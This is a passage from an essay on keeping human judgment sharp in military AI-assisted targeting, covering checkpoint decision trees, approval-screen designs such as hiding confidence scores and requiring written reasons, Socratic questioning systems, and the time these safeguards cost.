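These reports don't show how many attackers the tree would identify, because the seven reports on attacks each recorded a single attacker but not whether that person had complied. Insurgents could also learn the rule and put two people in a car, though Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that armies could then adapt the tree. Soldiers may need better optics to count the people in a distant vehicle.

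How the army teaches the decision tree partly determines whether it strengthens a soldier's judgment. A soldier who has only memorized the questions is deferring to the people who wrote them, but one who knows why the number of occupants comes first can notice when that question becomes less reliable because attackers have started traveling in pairs. Either soldier can explain a decision more easily than someone who relied on a score, because the tree contains only three reasons.

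### Changing the approval screen

Talbert, who described the triage trap, also proposes changes to how officers approve targets. One is to show the software's recommendation but hide its confidence score until the officer has recorded an initial judgment, so that a high score doesn't sway that judgment. The officer could still be influenced by the software's label for the target, such as "rocket launcher". A stricter version would hide the label too.

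The best evidence for this proposal comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think analytically before relying on an AI system. These reduced overreliance significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others. An army can't assume that all its officers enjoy it, and tired officers may look for ways around a screen they dislike.

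Talbert also wants the decision-maker to write one sentence on why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and the strike to wait if nobody can state the reason plainly. An investigator could check "Fired on the town at 9:40, orchard empty since dusk", whereas "High-confidence launcher" only repeats what the screen shows. Talbert offers no experiment on this measure and admits that it can become a formality under pressure. An army could check for this by counting how many sentences contain a fact that isn't in the label or score.

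The remaining change to the screen is to make questioning a target as easy as approving it. Talbert warns that if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five, approval becomes the default. There is indirect evidence that such small obstacles matter. Herzog and Hertwig report that an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening distracting apps cut use of those apps by 57 percent after six weeks. However, those people had chosen the delay themselves and were not making lethal decisions.

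None of these changes is a lasting boost in itself, because each alters the situation rather than the officer's skills. Equal clicks remove a nudge toward approval. The other two encourage reflection, as some nudges do, but a nudge must be easy to avoid, so if officers can't skip them, they are rules. They could still become boosts through practice. To test this, an army could remove the entry fields after six months and see whether officers still form a view before looking at the score.

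Software could also ask the commander questions. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) fears that people will lose their autonomy if they rely on AI to frame their choices and be overwhelmed if they refuse its help. He proposes Socratic systems that support open-ended inquiry. Such a system might ask what the commander would expect to see if the object were a farm truck, instead of ranking the launcher first. This could build a habit of looking for other explanations. But the system would steer the commander just as a ranking does if it always asked about missed launchers and never about families.

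### When there is too little time

Suppose a commander takes 10 seconds to make an initial judgment on each nominated target and 20 seconds to write a reason for each approval. With twelve nominations and three approvals, the two steps would take three minutes in total. A 20-minute review would leave 17 minutes for the evidence, but a review at 20 seconds per target would leave only five seconds per target.

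Talbert accepts that commanders must forgo some of these safeguards in missile defense or against a swarm of drones, where a few seconds can determine who survives. For planned strikes, he thinks the safeguards are worth the delay. If a launcher is about to fire, the commander may have to skip the written sentence, but if the hurry comes from a superior's deadline, the army should change the deadline.

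Skills learned beforehand take much less time to use during an operation. When applied to the Afghan reports, the checkpoint tree needed an average of 1.2 pieces of information per vehicle, and the first question was enough in 84 percent of cases. Even in missile defense, where nobody has time to count during an attack, a commander can work out the expected number of false alarms the day before, when deciding whether to let the system fire automatically.
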